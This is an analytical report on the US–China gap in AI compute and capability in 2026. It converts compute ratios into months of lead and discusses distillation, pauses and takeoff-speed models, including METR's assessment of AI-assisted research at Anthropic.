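Two other episodes show that stronger intervention is possible. Senior officials reportedly discussed buying government stakes in major AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested giving the government shares (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). Stakes in several companies would give the government more influence over any later merger, but would not by themselves combine the companies' compute. In February 2026, Anthropic faced possible compulsion under the Defense Production Act, the law used in the scenario, according to the newsletter ExoBrain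 (2026). That dispute, over Anthropic's refusal to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, shows that officials would consider using the law against an AI company, though seizing several companies' data centres would be a far larger step.

### How the forecast compares with 2026

The scenario's authors did well on the amount of compute and badly, so far, on how China would organise it.

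| | Forecast | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World compute at the end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | About 40 million in November, if the recent trend continued |
| China's compute in mid-2026 | 3 million H100e | 2.2 million from official figures; 2.7 million from Epoch AI's estimates |
| China's share of world compute | 12–15% | About 10% |
| Leading US company's share | 14% | Very roughly 15% |
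| China's project in late 2026 | About half of national compute, and over 80% of new chips | No public evidence of a single project |
| Largest Chinese site | 2 million H100e in early 2027 | More than 100,000 chips at Zhengzhou, the largest pool on the national network |

The leading company's 15% share is extrapolated from Dean's estimate that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in the following year, and assuming the same growth in 2026 gives about 6 million H100e in November. An error in the starting figure or slower growth in 2026 could easily move the share by several percentage points.

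China's official total is also lower than outside estimates. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports 2,592 exaflops (one exaflop is a thousand petaflops) at the end of September, or about 2.6 million H100e if the figure is for 16-bit calculations. Official statistics may leave out smuggled chips and some private clusters. The same report counts 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each, so China has many sites large enough for serious work, but its chips are widely spread.

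The largest American site, the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, is much bigger than Zhengzhou, with about 700,000 H100e. If Zhengzhou's chips are similar to Huawei's Ascend 910C, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rate at 0.4 H100e, its first 100,000 chips amount to only 40,000 H100e. A private Chinese company may have a larger cluster that it hasn't disclosed. But a site like the scenario's Tianwan would be hard to hide, because it would use about 2 gigawatts of power and need most of the new chips that Chinese companies are trying to buy.

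An agreement to share algorithms or model weights would be much easier to hide, and the scenario's project begins with a secret one. But from the outside, Chinese AI still looks like a contest among several companies. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines how China might release a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It names Z.ai as the developer but says a real model could come from the makers of Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen or any other laboratory.

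If China pooled two thirds of its domestic compute now, its project would have about 2.7 million H100e, and the leading American company would have about 2.3 times as much. Using the official Chinese total instead would raise the ratio to about 3. Both ratios are above the scenario's 1.5 to 2, mainly because China has a smaller share of the world's chips than the scenario projected.

The scenario's forecast of China's lag has been more accurate than its forecast of pooling. The scenario puts the best Chinese company about six months behind the leader in 2026, when nationalisation has only just begun. Z.ai is six to seven months behind in cyber skills, which is close to the forecast, although it has only a small fraction of the leader's compute and no national project supporting it.

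## How many months of lead does a compute advantage buy today?

In 2026, evaluators found that the best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones. The American advantage in compute would suggest a gap of well over a year. The gap is smaller mainly because Chinese developers don't have to rediscover what American developers already know. They can read published methods, train on the outputs of American models and rent American chips.

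### What evaluators have measured

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. On 1 May, it published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested (CAISI 2026). In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only the skills needed to attack computer systems.

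| Evaluator | What it compared with the frontier | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, many benchmarks | 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open models, many benchmarks | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | April 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber skills | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
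| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI calculated the seven-month average from the gap on each day of the period, treating scores within one point as equal. At the end of 2025, for example, the best Chinese score was 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored about 1.5 points higher in April, so the gap was eight and a half months. The gap grows daily until a new Chinese model narrows it, which partly explains the wide range. It reached its 14-month maximum just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

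The four-month figure is for open models, which anyone can download. They are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese models because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open. But Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months. The open models were also 8 points behind on the index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. Most of the apparent narrowing from seven months to four therefore comes from how Epoch AI treated uncertain scores.

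Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger. Developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, and closed developers don't always release their best models. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. The true gap could also be smaller. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, notes that Chinese developers are starting to keep their best models closed. A comparison of open models would miss those.

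CAISI's results show how much the choice of benchmarks matters. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report and eight months behind on CAISI's. On a public mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in CAISI's comparison, scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 44% and 78%.

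To combine such results, CAISI used a method from school testing. It gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from all the results at once:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's rescaled version of θ, a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its capability. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task roughly 13 times as high, so eight months is a large gap in practice. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes selective reporting less likely, but it is part of the department that runs the export controls.

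UK AISI found that the gap also depends on the length of the task. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months that UK AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But UK AISI warned against applying the result to other skills, or assuming that open models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

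### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. Axios reported in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that China had caught up.

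Moonshot's own results supported this view. Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But Moonshot ran every benchmark at maximum effort, which typically used many more tokens than similar tests of its rivals. In outside testing, UK AISI and CAISI found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The commentator thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind overall, with a best guess of six.

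A gap in scores can also look very different from a gap in months. In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst calculated that the best Chinese model trailed Anthropic's by only 3% on the benchmark LiveBench, scoring 81.1 against 83.4. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year (The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026)). In late November, the best Chinese model trailed the leading American model by 28% on Artificial Analysis' index, scoring 47 against 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. When many models score near the top of a benchmark, their scores are close even if the models differ widely on harder work. Artificial Analysis had also just added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so its figure doesn't show that the gap suddenly grew.

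The same Tom's Hardware article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, a projection based on the new limits on rented chips and copying. The newest measurement in months is still Epoch AI's six to seven.

### Converting a compute ratio into months

If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the compute ratio determines how long the rival takes to reach the amount of compute the leader has now:

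lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth factor)

At the 3.4-fold yearly growth that Dean forecast for the leading company, a ratio of 2 means a lag of about 7 months, and a ratio of 5 means a lag of about 16 months. Each doubling of the ratio adds about 7 months.

Slower growth makes the lag longer. At 2.25-fold annual growth, a ratio of 5 means a lag of 24 months instead of 16. A shortage of memory or money in the United States could therefore leave China further behind in months even if the ratio stayed the same.

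The formula converts the national compute ratio of about 5.5 in November 2026 to a lead of 17 months. Comparing the largest company in each country gives a longer lead, unless China pools its chips. But the gap has been measured at seven months, which the formula would predict for a ratio of only 2.

### Why the measured gap is shorter

#### Methods spread

The formula assumes that a rival 16 months behind has both the compute and the methods that the leader had 16 months ago. If the rival can use the leader's current methods, it needs less compute to reach the same capability and catches up sooner.

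If we assume that software efficiency triples every year while compute grows 3.4-fold, the leader's effective compute grows about tenfold a year (3.4 × 3). A rival with a fifth of the leader's compute that learns every new method immediately also has a fifth of its effective compute. At tenfold annual growth, that puts the rival 8 months behind, compared with 16 months if only compute were growing. If new methods take six months to reach the rival, the lag is 11 months, because each month of delay adds about two weeks.

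Many methods do spread quickly. vLLM, a program anyone can download, lets the same chips handle two to four times as much work when running a model, according to Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They also found that Chinese developers widely use open models from American companies. Published weights reveal a model's design and give other developers something to build on.

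The next table applies both assumptions to the chip supplies in dispute. It uses a Chinese total of 5.2 million H100e, including rented chips, and an American total 5.5 times as large. Each licensed chip counts as one H100e, and American compute stays the same.

| Change in Chinese compute | US advantage | Lag if the rival learns methods late | Lag if it learns them immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
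| None | 5.5 | 17 months | 9 months |
| Loses all rented chips | 7.2 | 19 months | 10 months |
| Gains the 600,000 H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 4.9 | 16 months | 8 months |
| Gains the 880,000 approved chips | 4.7 | 15 months | 8 months |
| Gains 3 million H200s | 3.5 | 12 months | 6 months |

On these assumptions, all the chips that American officials had approved by May 2026 were worth about one to one and a half months of lead. Evaluators disagree about the size of the lead by more than that, so nobody could reliably detect the effect in benchmark scores. The effect could still matter if sales continued on that scale every year.

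#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers show how to solve a problem step by step, which can replace a lot of expensive trial and error. But the developer still needs chips for the training.

Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese developers use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. Neither side is neutral, and nobody has published an independent estimate of how many months distillation saves.

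The pattern in Chinese models' scores fits distillation. A distilled model should do well on the kinds of questions its developer asked the original model, and worse on unusual or long tasks. The Decoder suggested distillation as an explanation for Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits. But tuning to public benchmarks would produce a similar pattern, so scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

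Distillation can bring a rival close to the leader, but the rival can't copy a model before someone has access to it. Distillation is also harder if the leader shows only the model's final answer and hides its reasoning. American companies increasingly do this, and Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. DeepSeek is reportedly already having trouble with such measures.

A rival that stole a model's weights would have the whole model without spending months collecting its answers. It could also steal a model that the developer had never released. A single theft could remove most of the lead in a few days, whatever the compute ratio. Shared methods and distillation could explain the measured gap without any theft.

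#### Old chips, rented chips and delays

The November 2026 ratio is also the wrong one for explaining models released that spring. Receiving and installing chips, running experiments, and training and testing a model can together take a developer more than a year. Many of the chips behind the models that CAISI and UK AISI tested therefore arrived in 2025 or earlier, when the American share of new compute was smaller.

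Some of the Chinese chips were older still. Jin and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s. Nvidia could sell those chips to China without a licence until October 2023. A company that bought heavily before a rule took effect can keep training on its stockpile for years, but its disadvantage grows as American companies install newer chips.

Rented chips reduce the ratio from about 7 to 5.5, which shortens the lead in the table by one to two months. Their effect on the best Chinese models may be larger. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, on chips they couldn't legally import.

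These delays also mean that the wider compute gap of 2026 may not show up in models until 2027. One possible early sign is that Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it has had less access to advanced chips since the United States tightened its rules on renting them.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper describes two scenarios for AI competition between the US and China in 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up for the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and military and by selling cheap models abroad.

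Anthropic argues that the difference depends mostly on American policy. To get the longer lead, it wants the government to stop chip smuggling, limit Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres, tighten controls on chip-making equipment and act against distillation.

Anthropic's evidence on compute is fairly strong. It cites one estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another estimate is that stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic also cites Chinese executives who blame export controls for their shortage of chips. It discounts Chinese officials who call the controls futile, because those officials may want to influence American policy. But executives who want to buy American chips also have a reason to stress how much they need them.

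A compute ratio of 11 converts to a lead of about 24 months if the rival learns methods late and about 12 months if it learns them immediately. These match the two ends of Anthropic's range, although Anthropic doesn't present the range as the result of this calculation. The national ratio could come close to 11. If the United States adds 50 million H100e in 2027, the ratio will reach about 10 by the end of that year if China again adds 2.6 million, or about 7.6 if China doubles its additions.

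A ratio of 11 might still not produce a 12-month lead. At today's ratio of 5.5, Chinese developers would be nine months behind even if they learned new methods immediately, yet most measured gaps are shorter than that. They therefore seem to benefit from distillation or other shortcuts as well. If they kept the same benefit at a ratio of 11, the lead would probably stay under a year. Anthropic's longer lead therefore requires curbing distillation as well as tightening chip controls.

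The paper's near-parity scenario requires much less change, because a gap of a few months is roughly what Epoch AI and UK AISI measured in the first half of 2026. So the paper is comparing a continuation of the present gap with a much larger one, though a few months could matter more in 2028 if AI is advancing faster by then.

Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. It competes with Chinese developers for customers, and distillation lets them offer similar abilities at a lower price. It also needs enormous numbers of chips, which could be easier to get if Chinese buyers were kept out of the market. Its proposal to promote American AI abroad would help sell its own products. These interests are a reason to treat the claim that a 12-to-24-month lead is achievable more cautiously than a measurement from a disinterested source, though they don't make the compute figures wrong.

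### Can efficiency make up for fewer chips?

However, Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who calculated the 3% gap, doubts that chip controls can preserve American superiority. He attributes China's progress to growing expertise and to researchers' skill at adapting models to domestic hardware.

Estimates of individual models' training compute support part of his case. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a sixteenth of GPT-5's training compute. A 16-fold ratio converts to a lag of 27 months, but V3.2 was only seven and a half months behind the American frontier when it appeared in December 2025. Compute doesn't reliably predict how American models rank either. xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but only very large errors would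 remove the pattern.

These figures count only the final training of each model. They leave out failed experiments and the compute that someone else spent on a model whose outputs the developer copied. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, which teaches an already trained model to reason and follow instructions, rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026 (cited by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). A comparison that mostly reflects initial training will therefore miss a growing part of frontier developers' work.

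The controls may have pushed Chinese researchers towards efficiency. After the 2022 rules, Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less compute, such as compressing models and adjusting only a small part of them. Jin and colleagues also measured how often programmers copied the code of language-model projects to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. This is a correlation, and other events in a fast-moving field could have contributed to it.

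Greater efficiency closes the gap only if Chinese developers improve faster than American ones. To cancel out a fivefold disadvantage in compute, they would need software five times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, that means being about 18 months ahead in methods. They would also have to keep those methods secret, which is hard to do while publishing their models. American companies can use any Chinese improvement they learn about and run it on more chips.

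Anthropic adds that discovering better methods takes compute. Qian reports that compute shortages leave Chinese researchers less free to experiment. A chip shortage can therefore slow efficiency improvements even while it gives researchers more reason to look for them.

Compute predicts which country leads, since every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025 was American. It predicts the size of the lead much less well, because the same compute ratio could give a lead of 8 months or 16, depending on how fast methods spread.

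### What a pause costs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that any slowdown by American developers for safety is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He argues that if they slow down for longer than the lead lasts, Chinese projects will overtake them.

The pauses of 2026 used little of the lead. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in one kind of training in August. Even if the pause had stopped all of OpenAI's progress, the company would have lost only half a month of lead.

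A pause at one company shortens the national lead even less if its American competitors continue. In September, OpenAI's best model was only 2 points ahead of Anthropic's on Epoch AI's index, a gap of less than two months at the usual rate of progress. If OpenAI alone had stopped, the American lead over China would have shrunk by at most that amount, because Anthropic would then have led. A joint pause by all the leading companies would shorten the national lead more.

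Companies could recover some of the time lost to a pause. If all American developers stopped research for three months but kept installing chips, they would resume with methods three months behind schedule and compute on schedule. If software efficiency triples and compute grows 3.4-fold each year, that would put them about six weeks behind their original path. The rival could gain even less if it depends on American methods and outputs, because it would have had fewer new ones to copy. But a long pause could reduce revenue and lead investors to fund fewer chips, which would make the loss permanent.

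Unlike pausing research, holding back a finished model doesn't slow the developer down. It reduces the lead that outsiders can measure and keeps rivals from distilling the model.

Nobody seems ready to say how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted stricter export controls for that reason, and none had a clear number. Qian expects the demand for a bigger lead to continue however large the lead becomes, because the demand comes more from fear of China than from measurements.

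Uncertainty about the present lead makes any number harder to choose. A three-month pause by all American developers would leave them five months ahead if China is now eight months behind, but only one month ahead if it is four months behind.

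## How much longer does takeoff last for a project short of compute?

A project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about six times as long as the leader to get through takeoff, according to simulations with the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times. A rival that has to do all its own research could therefore enter takeoff a few months behind the leader and finish it years behind. Being able to copy or steal the leader's work would remove most of that delay.

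These figures are for a lower level of compute. Slower growth in compute has a different effect. Export controls can cause both, but the models treat them separately.

### A lower level of compute

AI Futures Project published the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* at the end of 2025. It forecasts when AI will reach milestones such as superintelligence and the "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

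The simulations run the same company twice. In the first run, the company's compute and staff stay constant after it reaches a milestone. In the second, it loses nine tenths of its research compute when it reaches the milestone and stays at the lower level. The slowdown factor is how many times longer the second run takes to reach the next milestone.

Research compute covers training runs, experiments and AI researchers, and the company cuts all three in the same proportion. Chips that serve customers don't count. If the leader has five times as many chips as its rival but uses a third of them to serve customers, while the rival uses all of its chips for research, the leader has only 3.3 times as much research compute.

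#### Why new software doesn't improve old training runs

Many takeoff models calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute a developer has ever used by the developer's current software efficiency. This gives the wrong answer after a large cut in compute, because it treats a new algorithm as if it improved training runs that finished years earlier.

Suppose a developer has spent 10²⁷ operations on training and then finds methods that are twice as efficient. To double its effective compute, it has to spend another 5 × 10²⁶ operations using the new methods, although the usual formula treats the doubling as immediate. If its chips perform 10²⁷ training operations a year, this takes six months. With a tenth of the chips, it takes five years, or somewhat less if the software keeps improving.

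The simulations use a modified version of the model that applies new software only to compute spent afterwards, because the usual formula can't represent the cut well. Dividing the developer's past training compute by ten in that formula would exaggerate the damage, since the developer still has its best AI system. Leaving the past total unchanged would understate it, because each new algorithm would then improve the whole total and progress would slow by half at most.

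#### From a cut to a slowdown factor

In the modified version, the rate of AI progress is the growth rate of effective compute:

growth rate of effective compute = T × S / E

A project with a tenth of the chips can run only a tenth as many training operations a year, so its progress slows tenfold at first. Software keeps getting more efficient, though, so each new operation adds more to the project's accumulated effective compute than the last. Progress speeds up again until effective compute is growing as fast as software efficiency.

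A second equation gives the growth of software:

growth rate of software efficiency = R / S^b

R is research effort, and b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. During takeoff, research effort depends mostly on experiment compute. If compute falls by a factor of k, research effort falls by a factor of k^e, where e is the elasticity of research effort to experiment compute. If e were 1, a project with a tenth of the chips would have a tenth of the research effort.

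The project short of chips also needs better software to reach the same capability. If it has a tenth of the chips and takes six times as long, it performs only 60% as many training operations. Its software has to be about 1.7 times as efficient to make up the difference, and the extra improvements are harder to find than the earlier ones. For a cut of k and a slowdown factor of N, the software must be k/N times as efficient, so:

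N = k^e × (k/N)^b

The first term is the loss of research effort, and the second is the added difficulty of finding better software. Solving for N gives:

N = k^((e + b) / (1 + b))

The slowdown would equal the loss of research effort, k^e, if improvements never got harder to find (b = 0), and would approach the full size of the cut if they got harder extremely quickly.

AI researchers polled for the model roughly estimated that ten times as much experiment compute would raise research effort 2.5-fold, which makes e about 0.4. The table shows the formula's results for a tenfold cut with this value of e.

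| How fast improvements get harder to find (b) | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 7.6 |

The median slowdown of 6 corresponds to an exponent of about 0.78, so a project with half the leader's compute takes 1.7 times as long, and one with a fifth takes 3.5 times as long.

#### How reliable the estimate is

In the simulations, the slowdown depends little on when the cut happens. With the median assumptions, it stays between 5.2 and 6 throughout takeoff. If the cut comes two years before the automated coder, when people still do more of the research, the median slowdown is about 5.

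Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast software efficiency is improving today. The next largest source is the elasticity, for which the main evidence is researchers' opinions. Few of them can have seen a frontier lab lose nine tenths of its chips. The formula also assumes that the elasticity stays the same across that tenfold range.

Two of the model's simplifications bias the result in opposite directions. The model treats AI progress as one continuous training run, but some advances require training a new AI system from scratch, which would hurt the smaller project more. The model also prevents the smaller project from moving chips to their most productive use. If it could run fewer AI researchers and more experiments, for example, it would lose less time.

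The formula describes long-run speeds, so it fits a rival that has been short of chips for years better than a company that has just lost them. The company would first go through the period when progress slows tenfold, while the rival would already have adapted and would have unusually efficient software for its level of capability.

### Slower growth in compute

The AI Futures Model can also show what happens if compute stops growing but doesn't fall. Under one set of Kokotajlo's assumptions, the leading company reaches the automated coder milestone in 2030 and superintelligence 16 months later.

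| When compute stops growing | Automated coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 16 months |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

A freeze in 2029 barely delays the automated coder but triples the length of takeoff. The effect builds up slowly because the company keeps the chips it already has and loses only those it would have added later.

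A freeze stops training runs from getting larger, and it slows software progress because the compute for experiments stops growing too. In a simplified version of the model, experiment compute accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and additional human researchers account for the rest. After a freeze, software progress therefore slows gradually towards about 30% of its normal rate.

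The sixfold slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute comes on top of this, because the simulations compare two companies whose compute has already stopped growing. A rival with frozen compute would fall even further behind a leader that kept adding chips.

#### When capability grows in proportion to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simpler model of slower growth. It measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes with a given reliability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the measure. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

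Their argument has three steps. Time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and improvements get harder to find. If training and experiment compute both grow at a steady rate, the algorithms soon settle into steady growth in proportion to them. The result is:

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

The constant c comes from past data. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, time horizons that had doubled every 7 months would double every 14.

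For the constant to stay the same, a given percentage increase in training compute must always produce the same percentage increase in time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Each family contains models of different sizes built with nearly the same algorithms, so most of the difference within a family comes from compute. After the researchers allowed for the families' different starting levels, a single slope for both explained 91% of the remaining variation in time horizon. Adjusting for how well each model balanced its size against its training data raised this to 95%.

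The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two families and 30 data points. Gains also levelled off a little for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues say the evidence is consistent with their theory but not decisive.

They then applied the equation to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, which stay close to the past trend until about 2028 and grow more slowly after that. In this projection, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows.

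This makes the forecast sensitive to its starting point. It starts from the progress made by 2025, and AI has since improved faster than that trend. If AI is closer to month-long tasks when compute growth slows, it has less progress left to make at the slower rate, so the delay should be shorter than four years. Other forecasts that used time horizons have also changed. The original AI Futures Model used them to set how much effective compute an automated coder would need, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

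The equation also implies that a rival with a fifth of the leader's chips, but whose chip stock grows equally fast, would progress at the same rate and stay a constant time behind. If both stocks grew 3.4-fold a year, the gap would be about 16 months. In the AI Futures Model, the same rival takes 3.5 times as long to get through takeoff. The results differ mainly because both sides keep adding chips in Whitfill and colleagues' model, while the takeoff simulations hold compute constant.

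Their model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more chips. They assume that only experiment compute limits algorithmic progress, so millions of AI researchers would add nothing unless they had more chips for experiments. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model. The main result stays the same if the number of researchers grows about as fast as compute, but the loss is smaller if it keeps growing while compute growth slows. The number of AI researchers might also keep growing for a while after compute growth slows, because better software can run more of them on the same chips.

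### How much does compute limit AI research?

#### The case for a software-driven takeoff

The case for a fast takeoff on fixed hardware rests on a feedback loop. AI that can do AI research improves the software, which makes the AI researchers more capable or lets the same chips run more of them, so the software improves faster. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the question into three parts: how much research speeds up when AI first automates it, whether progress then accelerates or slows, and how far software can improve before it reaches a physical or mathematical limit.

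The second part depends on a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1. Each doubling of software efficiency takes about 70% as long as the one before if r = 2, and twice as long if r = 0.5. r is lower if improvements quickly get harder to find, or if researchers working in parallel get in each other's way.

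The parameter r helps reconcile Forethought's argument with Whitfill and colleagues' result. If r is 0.5, software improves in the long run only as fast as compute grows, so slower chip deliveries also slow software progress. If r is above 1, progress can accelerate even without new chips. Forethought expects r to fall as software nears its limits, so a takeoff could begin without new chips and come to depend on them later.

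Chip controls still matter in a software-driven takeoff, because a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips can run far fewer AI researchers, even if experiments aren't the main constraint. In one rough calculation with this kind of model, ten times as much training compute makes progress four times as fast. A project with a tenth of the compute would then take about four times as long, which is within the 3.5-to-8 interval.

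#### The case that compute is the limit

In AI Futures Project's forecast behind *AI 2027*, near-superintelligent AI increases the number of researchers 1,000-fold, and each is as productive as the best human researchers. Progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers have too few chips to test their ideas. If the speed of progress follows a power law in the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers make progress about 2.9 times as fast.

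AI Futures Project uses this result to argue that even two to four times as much scientific talent would barely help China make up for its chip shortage. The argument is convincing once AI researchers vastly outnumber human ones, but less so before takeoff, because the same power law would make a country with four times the talent progress almost twice as fast. AI Futures Project also doubts that China has such an advantage, since American companies recruit from all over the world.

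It also cites OpenAI's spending of six times as much on compute as on staff, which suggests that the company valued additional chips highly. But that figure includes compute used to serve customers, so it is weak evidence about research alone.

The AI Futures Model has a tighter limit on the gains from programming. Under its median assumptions, 100 times as much coding labour roughly doubles research effort, and no amount of coding labour alone can raise it more than 15-fold. Extra coding labour doesn't remove the need to choose which experiments to run, or the need for chips to run them.

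Past algorithmic advances also suggest that a chip shortage makes new algorithms less useful. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measured how much compute different advances save. Three that work at any scale change how a model normalises its numbers, encodes word order and calculates attention. Together they cut the compute needed for a small model by a factor of about 3.5. Advances that depend on large amounts of compute can reduce compute needs by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only for developers with enough chips to use them, so a rival short of compute could know about such a method and still gain little from it.

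Limits on how much research can be done in parallel could favour the rival. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on how such limits could delay a technological singularity even after AI automates research. If a discovery requires ten experiments, each depending on the last, ten times as many chips won't produce it ten times sooner. The more research is like this, the less the leader gains from its extra chips.

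#### What METR found at Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic reviewing data on unreleased models and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

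METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This is hard to reconcile with Whitfill and colleagues' equation, in which capability can't grow faster unless compute does. But their equation also includes experiment compute, and METR's statement covers only training, so Anthropic could have sped up its research partly by running many more experiments.

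The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI may be improving faster than on open-ended research.

In a poll, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, individual productivity rose far more than the company's rate of progress, as one would expect if compute or some other constraint held back the research. But METR treated the poll as very weak evidence. Employees may have overestimated the benefit, and the model was too new for its full effect to show up in finished models.

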